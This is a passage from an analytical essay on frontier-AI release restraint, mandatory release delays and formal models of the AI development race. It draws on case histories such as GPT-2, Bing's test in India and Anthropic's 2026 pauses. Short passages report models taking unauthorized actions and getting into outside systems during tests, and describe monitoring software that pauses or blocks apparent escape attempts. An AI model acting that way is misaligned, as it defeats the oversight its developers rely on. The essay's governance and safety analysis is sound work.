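A company could follow all four measures and still release a model that its auditor considered dangerous, since the accord has no rule on what happens to a release while a problem remains open. Nothing in the accord would slow a company down enough to make an escape clause for competition necessary. Basu summed up the current terms as "police yourselves", though the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

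### Models that companies held back

A company's past conduct is better evidence of what it will do than its written rules, which show what it is prepared to promise. The record of that conduct goes back to 2019.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. It released bigger versions in stages. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released its own largest version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

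OpenAI had held the model back for nine months, but for about the last two the hold prevented very little because anyone could download the copy. GPT-2 wasn't a commercial product, so *c* was small. The case is better evidence of how quickly *s* can rise than of a company giving in to pressure.

Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but kept it private, partly out of concern that releasing it would set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

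The hold meant that Anthropic missed a chance to be first with a product that became enormously popular. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, seems to have this kind of decision in mind when he writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The benefit to everyone else was smaller, since the hold can have delayed public chatbots of that quality by a few months at most. Anthropic held back while doing so could still delay such chatbots, and stopped after a rival had released one.

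The clearest override also dates from 2022. OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve major releases. Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine, built on an early form of GPT-4, with users in India without the board's approval. No rival had shipped first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disclosed the test to the *New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft at first disputed his account and later confirmed it.

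Microsoft was trying to catch up with Google in search, so competition may well have played a part. The people running the test may also have considered it an experiment rather than a release, or not bothered with the procedure. Whatever the reason, the company had agreed to a joint safety board and then went ahead without it, and the public learned of this more than a year later from someone who had left.

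### Restricted release in 2026

A developer can withhold a model from the public and still give some organisations access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, but did not offer it to the general public. It gave access to large technology and security companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The aim was to let them repair flaws before attackers with similar models found them.

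A week later OpenAI announced its own model for security work, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and also limited it to vetted users. In a prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI would have done best to sell a comparable model to everyone while Anthropic held back. Its similar restriction is a small piece of evidence that the developers are in a stag hunt instead.

This is only a small piece of evidence, because the restriction may not have cost either company much. The organisations with early access were among the likeliest buyers of such a model, and a public scandal over AI-assisted hacking would have been bad for business. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that by September both companies were routinely releasing some models to selected partners first. The practice had spread without a law, which suggests that companies can afford this form of restraint.

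### The pauses of August and September 2026

In August OpenAI found that an upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, and introduced new safety practices. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety work. But Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the disagreement could put the two companies on different release schedules just as both were preparing to go public.

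For a short time, OpenAI was more cautious than its closest competitor, which argued that a pause was unnecessary. That goes against the simple prediction that no company will slow down unless its competitor does. But new safety practices aren't the same as a delay, and a company that has just found a serious risk in its own model has a reason to act that its competitor lacks.

Anthropic paused some training and other work after its models got into outside systems during tests. By the start of September, it had resumed most of that work under new safeguards, according to Axios. Both companies were slowing or pausing some training and releases by then, but neither was stopping entirely.

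Around the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic both built automatic pauses into their daily work. At OpenAI, monitoring software alerts the safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and the activity pauses if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's software blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape a test, ends the task and calls a human. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts welcomed the controls and pauses, though some wanted more. These stops interrupt one task for minutes or hours and give rivals almost no chance to get ahead, which may be why the companies were willing to leave the decision to software.

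### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to give Anthropic time to protect the models' weights against theft and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model follows its users' intentions and human values. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

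Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. This pause resembles a veto most closely. It has no fixed end and lasts until the classifiers that catch misuse have improved. Constantin adds that the pause delayed some launches, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including several senior people who lead its work on making models more capable.

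Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a typical lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. Anthropic's own appendix would have obliged it to delay if it had a significant lead, but his remark suggests that the company didn't think it had one, so the pause looks voluntary.

Competitors didn't announce matching delays, so Anthropic was holding back alone while its rivals openly carried on. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind had credited AI that helps to improve AI for the latest big advance in its Gemini models. OpenAI echoed the calls for guardrails, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), but supporting rules is a much smaller commitment than delaying training.

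Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the pause, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. If shareholders had expected the delay to make Anthropic fall behind its competitors, the price should have fallen. The pause also counts against Senator Schatz's worry that companies would not restrain themselves around a stock market listing, since Anthropic's shares had begun trading only that month.

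However, one morning's price is weak evidence. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Investors may have been buying because of those rumours, and they may also have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be powerful.

The announcement did not settle the argument with Anthropic's critics. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months, some arguing that it had pushed the whole industry towards AI systems that build their own successors. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On this view, a company can delay its next model by six weeks and still have done more than its share to speed up the race.

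As of early December the pause was only days old. It is good evidence that a leading developer will start a pause on its own, but it doesn't yet show how long the developer will continue once a rival releases something better.

### Sorting the cases

| Case | Who was holding back | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI's management | Restraint that held for nine months, the last two with a copy in circulation |
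| Bing in India, 2022 | A joint OpenAI–Microsoft board | Override |
| Claude, 2022 | Anthropic's management | Restraint that held until after a rival shipped |
| Changes to Anthropic's thresholds, 2024 and 2025 | Anthropic's management and board | Loosened criteria |
| OpenAI's rule on rivals, 2025 | OpenAI's management | Escape clause |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | Anthropic's management and board | Abandoned pledge, with a conditional one in its place |
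| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic's management | Restraint that held at launch, with a rival following suit |
| Anthropic's November pauses, 2026 | Anthropic's management | Too early to sort |

Only the Bing case involves a separate body whose approval a company needed, and that body did not stop the company. One case is far too few to estimate a failure rate. In nearly all the other cases, the people who made the pledge would also have borne the consequences of keeping it, so these cases provide little evidence of how a separate committee whose members were protected from dismissal would have behaved.

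The public may also not notice when a veto works. If OpenAI's committee told management to spend another month on safeguards and management complied, the public would see an ordinary release, perhaps a little late. Kolter told the Associated Press in late 2025 that he could not say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes, because its proceedings are confidential. Failure would be just as hard to detect, because outsiders could not distinguish a committee that had stopped objecting from one that never had cause to object.

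Competition can also push companies towards restraint, which makes the causes harder to identify. Amodei argues that a careful company starts a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing about it from a few people. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible and fits how quickly rivals copied Anthropic's first policy. It probably works better for practices that are easy to copy than for withholding a finished model.

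The companies themselves say that acting alone has limits. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the incentive to break a pause quietly would be enormous, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (Quartz (2026)). In the same week OpenAI argued that no single lab should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). A company that says only governments can slow the race also has an excuse for not slowing down itself.

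In his November essay, Amodei proposed that all developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone may use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic's own trial of the idea, which he also describes, lasts 14 days, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the delay he proposes for everyone.

Amodei called the 14 days an experiment that may grow longer, so caution about an untried procedure could explain part of the gap between 14 days and 60. The 14-day wait also restricts internal deployment rather than release. Even so, the gap is probably the closest thing on record to a company's own estimate of how much longer it would wait if its rivals had to wait too.

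## How does the same delay for every developer change the incentives?

Developer A finishes training a model on day 0 and wants to test it for 45 days. Developer B finishes a comparable model on day 20 and is content to test it for 10 days. Without a law, B releases its model on day 30 and A on day 45, so A loses its 20-day lead because it tested for longer.

Suppose the law makes every covered developer wait at least 45 days after finishing a model. A still ships on day 45, since it was going to spend that time testing anyway. B finished training 20 days after A, so it can't ship until day 65. A keeps its 20-day lead, and B gains nothing from its short tests.

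Each developer waits for the longer of two periods, its own testing time or the legal minimum:

release day = day the model is finished + max(own testing time, legal minimum).

The law adds 35 days to B's schedule and none to A's, so the hastiest developer is delayed the most. A developer that tests for longer than 45 days can still release a day earlier by cutting a day of tests, but any other developer saves no time by cutting tests. In the hold-or-ship game, the law means that no developer can ship until the wait is over.

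To put A first, the minimum only has to exceed A's testing time minus its head start, which is 45 − 20 = 25 days. A 30-day minimum would put A ahead by 5 days. A 21-day minimum, the length of the access window in Warner's earlier bill, would let B release first, on day 41.

B might finish in 10 days without being careless, because it has enough computers or good enough tools to run all of A's tests in that time. It would still lose the same 35 days, so the delay also weakens the reward for inventing faster tests.

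B also has little reason to spend the extra time on tests. They take staff and computing power, and more thorough testing is more likely to find something that extends the wait. Customers might give B a reason. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on accountability in frontier AI, argues that hospitals and banks should prefer a developer that can say who checked the system, who could have stopped it and who owns the outcome, because they have to defend the decisions they make with AI. But the paper concedes that this works only if buyers, insurers and owners ask. If they don't, the first company to invest in governance spends money for no return, and only the law can put its competitors under the same burden. A uniform delay equalizes one part of that burden, the lost time.

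### When the clock starts

All of this assumes that the clock starts when the developer finishes the model. Other starting events give quite different results.

| Rule | A ships | B ships | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | Day 45 | Day 30 | B, by 15 days |
| 45 days from finishing the model | Day 45 | Day 65 | A, by 20 days |
| 45 days from filing test results | Day 90 | Day 75 | B, by 15 days |
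| 45 days from filing any version, if B files 35 days before finishing | Day 45 | Day 30 | B, by 15 days |

If the clock starts when a company files its test results, the legal wait begins only after testing ends. Both companies ship 45 days later than they would have without a law, which gives everyone more time, but B is still first by 15 days, so the reward for short tests is unchanged.

The last row shows the race to start the clock under a law that accepts whatever version a developer files. B then ships when its own tests end or 45 days after filing, whichever is later. If it files a half-trained version 35 days before the final one is ready, the legal wait ends on day 30 and doesn't delay its release. For most of that wait, nobody could have tested the model that B eventually releases.

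*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post proposing a legally required wait before internal use, offers one remedy. The developer would send an auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety tests until the wait ended. The required wait would be 10 days at first and might later rise to 90. Any further training changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the developer couldn't start the wait for a finished model by submitting the hash of a half-trained one. If the same rule applied to release, B would have to file on day 20 and wait until day 65 to ship.

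Requiring an exact match would undermine a law meant to encourage testing, because it would delay developers who fix the faults they find. Suppose B discovers a dangerous fault on day 50 and has retrained the model to remove it by day 55. The repaired weights need a new filing, which moves release to day 100. If B keeps quiet about the fault, it can release the model on day 65, 35 days earlier.

B might instead leave the weights alone and add a filter that screens the model's answers, which would work fine for some faults but poorly for others. The proposal lets the auditor clear one named version early, but only in an emergency involving a specific incident, such as a harmful model already causing damage. An ordinary repair before release probably wouldn't qualify.

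A legislature could instead let one filing cover later versions that are similar enough, an option that annawang also lists. Someone would then have to decide whether each new model qualifies.

Frequent filing would reduce the problem. A developer that filed a version every week during training would nearly always have one that had completed its wait, and it would ship the model it had 45 days ago instead of its newest. annawang wants developers to submit versions continually, so she would let training continue during the wait. If each filing stopped work on the next version, developers would file as rarely as they could.

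### Reviews that outlast the legal minimum

Suppose A's committee finds the test results worrying and asks for 90 days. Under the 45-day law, B ships on day 65 and A on day 90, so B is first again.

The law still helps A a little by cutting B's lead from 60 days to 25. A's head start also lets it test for up to 65 days without falling behind B, compared with 45 if both had finished on the same day. Beyond 65 days, A is holding back alone, and its loss of position, the *c* in the committee's rule, starts to count again.

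This is a serious weakness, because the models that most need holding back may well be the ones that need the longest reviews. No fixed minimum could fully protect a company that pauses releases indefinitely, as Anthropic did with its general releases. A longer minimum would protect more reviews, but it would also delay every harmless model longer.

The minimum delay could also become a norm. An executive who wants to ship on day 45 could tell the safety committee that Congress thought 45 days was enough.

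### Hockey helmets

Developers might want a law like this even if they would never wait 45 days on their own. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed the same pattern in ice hockey, when professional players rarely wore helmets.

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) opens with the brain injury that Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered from a stick. *Newsweek* then looked into why players didn't wear helmets. Some were vain or feared ridicule, and many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't because the other players didn't. He added that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one. Another player, Don Awrey, vowed after seeing Green that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling reports that he did not wear one.

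A 2005 Taipei Times column, written after Schelling won the Nobel prize in economics, reports that players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret.

Schelling extends the prisoner's dilemma from two players to any number, *n*, each of whom does better when more of the others show restraint. He defines *k* as the size of the smallest group whose members gain by restraining themselves even if nobody else does. If *k* is smaller than *n*, a rule can benefit those who obey it without binding everybody, although free riders benefit more.

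The success of a release delay seems to depend more on how many developers remain outside it than on how many it covers. In this way it is more like a limit on catching whales than a shared lighthouse. Whalers can build a lighthouse if enough of them contribute to spread the cost, even if others use the light for free. But if enough outsiders hunt freely, whalers who limit their catch gain nothing by it, however many of them there are. Similarly, one developer outside the delay with a comparable model can take the customers and enable much of the harm, so foreign rivals matter a great deal to the argument.

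Schelling also describes cases where the advantage of staying out grows as more people join, and this probably applies to AI releases. If only one of five developers waits 45 days, a developer that ships early still shares the market with three others, but if four wait, the fifth has the new generation of models to itself for 45 days. Evasion would therefore be most profitable when everyone else obeyed, and a legislature would have to set its penalties for that case.

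The comparison with hockey has limits. Schelling assumes that all the players are in the same position, but the 45-day law delays B by 35 days and A not at all. B might well vote against it in a secret ballot, and A might support it simply because it puts A first. A helmet also protects its wearer, while much of the benefit of a release delay goes to outsiders who have no vote. A developer's support for a delay is therefore weaker evidence that the delay is a good idea than the players' votes were for helmets.

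A mandatory delay is also harder to enforce than a helmet rule. Schelling notes that it matters whether anyone can observe individual choices. A referee can see whether a player is wearing a helmet, and a regulator can see when a developer releases a model, but a developer can much more easily hide the day it finished training.

### Speed bumps and batches in stock trading

Under the 45-day law, A and B ship 20 days apart because they finished training 20 days apart. The law removes the reward for rushing the tests, but each day saved in training still makes the release a day earlier. Some of the pressure to rush may move from the people who test the model to the people who filter its training data or teach it to refuse dangerous requests.

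Stock exchanges have a similar problem on a much shorter timescale. Most process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. When a price changes in Chicago, the first trader to reach an exchange near New York can buy at the old price, so a lead of a thousandth of a second can win the whole profit. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame this market design for the money traders spend on speed. They looked at a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that track the same share index. As traders got faster, the typical chance to profit from a gap between the two prices shrank from 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 to 7 thousandths in 2011, but the profit per chance hardly changed.

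Making every order wait doesn't solve this. If one trader is a millisecond ahead of another and the exchange delays both orders equally, the first is still a millisecond ahead. The American exchange IEX has such a delay, known as a speed bump. According to a 2020 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, the speed bump "by itself" doesn't protect publicly displayed orders or hidden ones at a fixed price. It helps hidden "pegged" orders, whose prices IEX adjusts as the wider market moves, by giving the exchange time to update those prices before a fast trader can take advantage of the old ones.

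An equal delay is useful when someone who isn't in the race gets work done during it. In AI, that could be an outside evaluator or the maintainers of software that a new model might help criminals attack.

The developers also keep working during the delay. A can use its waiting model to help build the next one, because a release delay doesn't cover internal deployment. Even a delay on internal use might slow them only modestly. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests Amodei's proposed wait in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the waiting one. The figures depend on a speculative forecast, but they fall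 well short of the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

Budish and colleagues propose that the exchange collect orders for an interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then settle them together in an auction at a single price. An order that arrives a millisecond earlier in the same interval gets no priority, so traders have to compete on price. A one-millisecond advantage still matters when news breaks just before an auction closes, which happens about 1% of the time.

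### Common release dates

The equivalent for AI would be a law that allowed covered developers to release new models only on set dates, perhaps every 90 days, and only after each model had completed its 45-day wait. If the next date is day 90, A and B release together, so B gains no advantage from its short tests, nor A from its head start. A's committee gets the 90 days it wanted without the company falling behind, which was not possible under the plain 45-day law.

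If the next release date is instead day 60, A ships then, but B finishes its wait on day 65 and has to hold its model until day 150. Because B missed the date by 5 days, it waits another 85 days, and A's 20-day head start becomes a 90-day lead.

A date will fall between the two companies in about 20 out of 90 cases, or 22% of the time, if their schedules bear no relation to the calendar. Whether that makes the race less intense depends on what a lead is worth:

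- If the first to release wins the same prize whatever its margin, common dates help a great deal. With a prize of 10, the average reward for a 20-day head start falls from 10 to about 2.2.
- If the prize grows in proportion to the lead, they change nothing on average, because a 22% chance of a 90-day lead is worth the same as a certain 20-day lead.
- If a long lead is worth disproportionately more, because the leader can use it to pull further ahead, they make the race worse.

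High-speed trading is close to a race with a single prize for whoever is first. AI is probably a mixture, because some of the publicity goes to whoever is first by a day, while customers and revenue build up over months. Leads in AI are also much longer relative to any practical interval between release dates. In trading, an interval of a tenth of a second is a hundred times as long as a one-millisecond lead. To match that ratio for a 20-day lead, a legislature would have to set release dates about five and a half years apart. If one developer led another by three months, which is not unusual among the leading American companies, and release dates were 90 days apart, the two would almost always release on different dates.

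Developers would also know the dates in advance, so they would rush most in the weeks before the filing deadline, when a company is most tempted to file an unfinished model.

Releasing all the models together creates different problems. Testing agencies would have to examine several models at once. Nobody could learn from one company's mistakes before the others released their models, and people who defend computer systems would face all the new tools on the same day.

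Defenders are at a disadvantage even when they get an AI model at the same time as attackers, according to *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026). The paper models a developer choosing how to release its AI, then a contest between a defender and an attacker. The same AI speeds up the attacker's work more, because a defender has to build and test a repair while an attacker only has to turn a flaw into a working attack. Giving defenders early access offsets this, and was the developer's best choice in 80–95% of the paper's simulated cases. The inputs for those simulations were estimates from language models questioned like a panel of experts, so the percentages depend on how accurate those estimates are.

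Common dates could include such a head start, with one date for defenders and a later one for the public. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which compares the effects of releasing and restricting powerful models, sets a strict condition for this to work. Defenders must have their protection in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute for the model. Suppose developer A gives defenders access on day 45 and plans a public release on day 90. If developer B starts selling a similar model on day 65, defenders have had only 20 days. A common public release date of day 90 gives them the full 45 days, provided no substitute appears from a developer the law doesn't cover. That is still too short if they need 60 days to repair their systems.

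Common release dates would also make some vetoes much more expensive. If the dates are day 90 and day 180 and A's committee wants 95 days, the company loses 90 days of sales for five more days of review. Under the plain 45-day law, it would lose only five. Monthly dates would reduce the loss from missing one to 30 days of sales, but a date would fall between the days A and B finish two-thirds of the time, which would restore most of the reward for finishing first.

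## What do formal models of the race say about a common rule?

Developers A and B trained their models on the same dates with or without the delay, but real developers would adjust to it, perhaps by training faster or by spending less on tests the law doesn't require. Economists and philosophers have built formal models in which developers choose how fast and how carefully to work, given what they expect their rivals to do. Nearly all of these models support a common rule, but usually one that limits how fast developers do research, whereas a release delay limits only when they may sell the results.

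### More teams and closer rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. (A journal published the paper in 2016, and most later models cite it.) Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, the result is a disaster for every team.

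Teams also want different things, which the model represents with a number *e*, for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that trims its precautions is more likely to win, but its AI is more likely to fail. When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, the two effects balance at

safety level = μ / (*e* × number of teams),

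up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both mean fewer precautions. With μ at 2 and *e* at 1, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes a disaster more likely here, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. However, adding teams makes a disaster less likely if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut their precautions, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

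The model supports a common rule because lowering every team's score equally doesn't change who wins. In the top right cell, all five teams choose a safety level of 0.4. If a law forced them all up to 1, every score would fall by 0.6 and each team would still have a one-in-five chance of winning. Each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.08 to 0.2, because the winner's AI would now always work. A release delay would have the same effect only if developers used the time to take the precautions this law requires.

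Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result about the number of firms using a different model. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though the expected value of winning is negative. According to the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), where two of the three researchers work, this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win.

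### Why a racing lab refuses to wait a month

Neither model has a timescale, so neither can show how much a common rule would slow the race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates the slowdown in months. Gan models three competing labs during a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

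Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. If labs spend 50% on capabilities, takeoff lasts 18 months. Cutting that share to 25% extends takeoff only to about 22 months, because each lab's computing power doubles every six months and a slower lab does its later research with more chips.

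In Gan's model, the danger rises with capability and with the speed of each advance, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. All of the benefit of going slowly comes from this learning. When Gan sets safety learning to zero, delay only adds months of exposure, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down.

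A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. Each lab therefore tries to maximize

chance that everyone survives × discount for arriving late × (prize × chance of winning it + value of the rest of the company).

The prize is commercial leadership, which is worth three times as much as the rest of the company. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three tie.

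Suppose one more month of delay at all three labs would cut the cumulative danger by 3 percentage points. (Gan measures danger as a running total, which for small amounts is close to a probability.) A single lab that waits gets only a third of that reduction, 1 point, because the other two carry on. Waiting lowers its chance of winning the prize by about 1.7 points, which reduces its expected payoff by about 2.5%. The delay in receiving the prize reduces the payoff by another 0.25%. The lab therefore chooses not to wait, because it would lose about 2.75% of its expected payoff and gain only 1% from the lower danger.

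If all three labs wait together, they get the full 3 points, nobody's chance of the prize changes, and they lose only the 0.25%. A racing lab will therefore wait a month only if the delay is worth at least 8.25 points, while labs under a common rule need it to be worth only 0.25, a 33-fold difference.

| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
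| Three labs, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06% still leaves room for research, because computing power doubles more than eleven times in 69 months. By the end, 0.06% of the lab's computing power is more than all it owned at the start.

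The last row is probably the most relevant to legislation, because no legislature is likely to delay AI by four extra years. With a limit of one extra year, the common rule achieves 28 of the 69 points of risk reduction.

Gan's common rule is the one that would be best for the labs. The calculation leaves out consumers who would have to wait for better models and everyone outside the labs who would suffer in a catastrophe.

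### When only one lab holds back

Gan also works out what happens if one lab restrains itself and the other two respond as they like.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if the same limit bound all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each row, the lone lab achieves somewhat less than a third of what the common rule would. In the first row, the rivals respond to the restrained lab by slowing down, from 50% to 35%. If they had ignored it, the chance of catastrophe would have been about 61%.

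The restrained lab finishes around four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to about 1%. Putting these figures into Gan's payoff formula shows that its expected payoff is roughly a fifth lower than if it had kept racing, while each rival's about doubles. Under the common rule, the expected payoffs of all three labs would more than triple.

A veto that somehow held would therefore do some good, but the lab that kept it would put itself at a disadvantage and help its competitors. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to move at the coordinated pace would not last.

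The models differ on how rivals react when one company becomes more cautious. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that can credibly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small step toward caution by slowing down if the prize is large enough and speeding up if it is smaller. In the main scenario, the prize is exactly at the threshold, so rivals don't react at all. A company therefore can't count on its rivals slowing down too, even if nobody doubts its sincerity.

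Gan applies the model to the White House accord, whose controls and audits leave each lab free to choose its own pace, so the race continues. Even if the accord pushed every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the labs would put the other 75% into research. The chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, because labs would use some of the extra safety to go faster. With the same safety spending under a common rule, the chance would be 4%.

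That offset could also weaken a release delay. If 45 days of testing made each model safer, developers would have a little more reason to hurry the next one.

In Gan's model, only one other arrangement slows labs to the coordinated pace, and it requires all of them to publish their capabilities findings immediately. A lab that does more research then brings the danger forward for every lab, including itself, without gaining a lead. Gan calls this arrangement an ideal. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research to themselves, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

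### How much the numbers depend on the inputs

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gould and Bostock used the same project's model of AI progress to test a waiting period. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose that share. Only the comparisons, such as 69 months against 18, are results of Gan's model, and Gan describes them as a scenario rather than an estimate.

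Some of the comparisons hold up well. If takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18, the common rule stretches it to 84, and the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to about 4%. Others move a lot:

- With two labs instead of three, the racing research share drops from 50% to 11% and the chance of catastrophe to 53%. With four, labs race at the maximum of 95%, and the chance is 81%.
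- If a head start counts for half as much in the contest, labs spend 8% on research and the chance of catastrophe is 49%.
- If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule still cuts it to about 4%, but that is a gain of 21 points instead of 69.

In Gan's model, the reward for being first can't explain the race if the chance of catastrophe from a full-speed takeoff is below about 12%. Labs would go at least as fast without that reward, because each bears only part of the danger it creates and wants its money sooner. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though for catastrophe in general rather than from a full-speed takeoff. If the risk is that low, a law that only removes the reward for being first would probably achieve less. A limit on research would still slow the labs, but it would prevent less harm.

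### Limiting research and limiting release

Suppose a law made each of Gan's labs wait 45 days after finishing before it could collect anything. All three collection dates would move back equally, so the gaps between them would stay the same, and so would each lab's chance of the prize. Every lab's payoff would shrink by about 0.4% because it would be paid later, whatever research share the lab picked. The best research share would therefore still be 50%, so takeoff would still take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during it.

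A release delay therefore does as little in Gan's model as the accord. It removes the reward for short tests, but the labs in the model don't run such tests. They compete only on the speed of their research, and the delay leaves the reward for that in place. Their payoff also doesn't include sales to customers, so a law about when they may sell barely changes their incentives.

Common release dates would also have little effect on this. In Gan's contest, the value of a short lead is almost exactly proportional to its length. A one-month lead adds about 1.7 percentage points to the chance of winning, and a two-month lead adds about 3.4. When a lead's value is proportional to its length, common release dates make no difference on average.

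The 69 months, the 6% and the lone lab's poor results are evidence about a cap on research, so they can't serve as evidence for a release delay. The general case for sharing a burden equally still applies, and for a release delay that burden is time spent testing.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of race pressure. A lab that finishes 45 days ahead of two tied rivals has about a 36% chance of winning the prize instead of 33%. If leads in AI are worth that little, a company could hold a 45-day review on its own without losing much of its chance of winning. But the 36% figure comes from Gan's assumption about how hard labs race, which nobody has measured.

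### What rivals can see

A release delay would also change what developers know about each other, and two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh suggest this could matter a great deal.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm developing at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster can end both firms' profits.

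How the firms behave depends on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half of full speed. The results then change at danger levels of 0.5 and 1:

- Below 0.5, the firms race. Both would rather race together than go slowly together, so they would oppose a common rule, even though the public might want one.
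- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the stag hunt.
- Above 1, racing is no longer stable. The leader gains by slowing for a while, even against a rival that never will.

A common rule is most useful to firms in the middle range, where it can determine which of the two outcomes they get. A credible promise might do the same.

Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm sees instantly what the other is doing, then add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. During the lag, rivals can't see the model, and it earns no profit and creates no risk. This lag is the closest thing to a release delay in any of the race models, and it makes cooperation harder. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can build at full speed without being noticed until its first fast-built model comes out. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the firm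 has a lead that the rival never closes.

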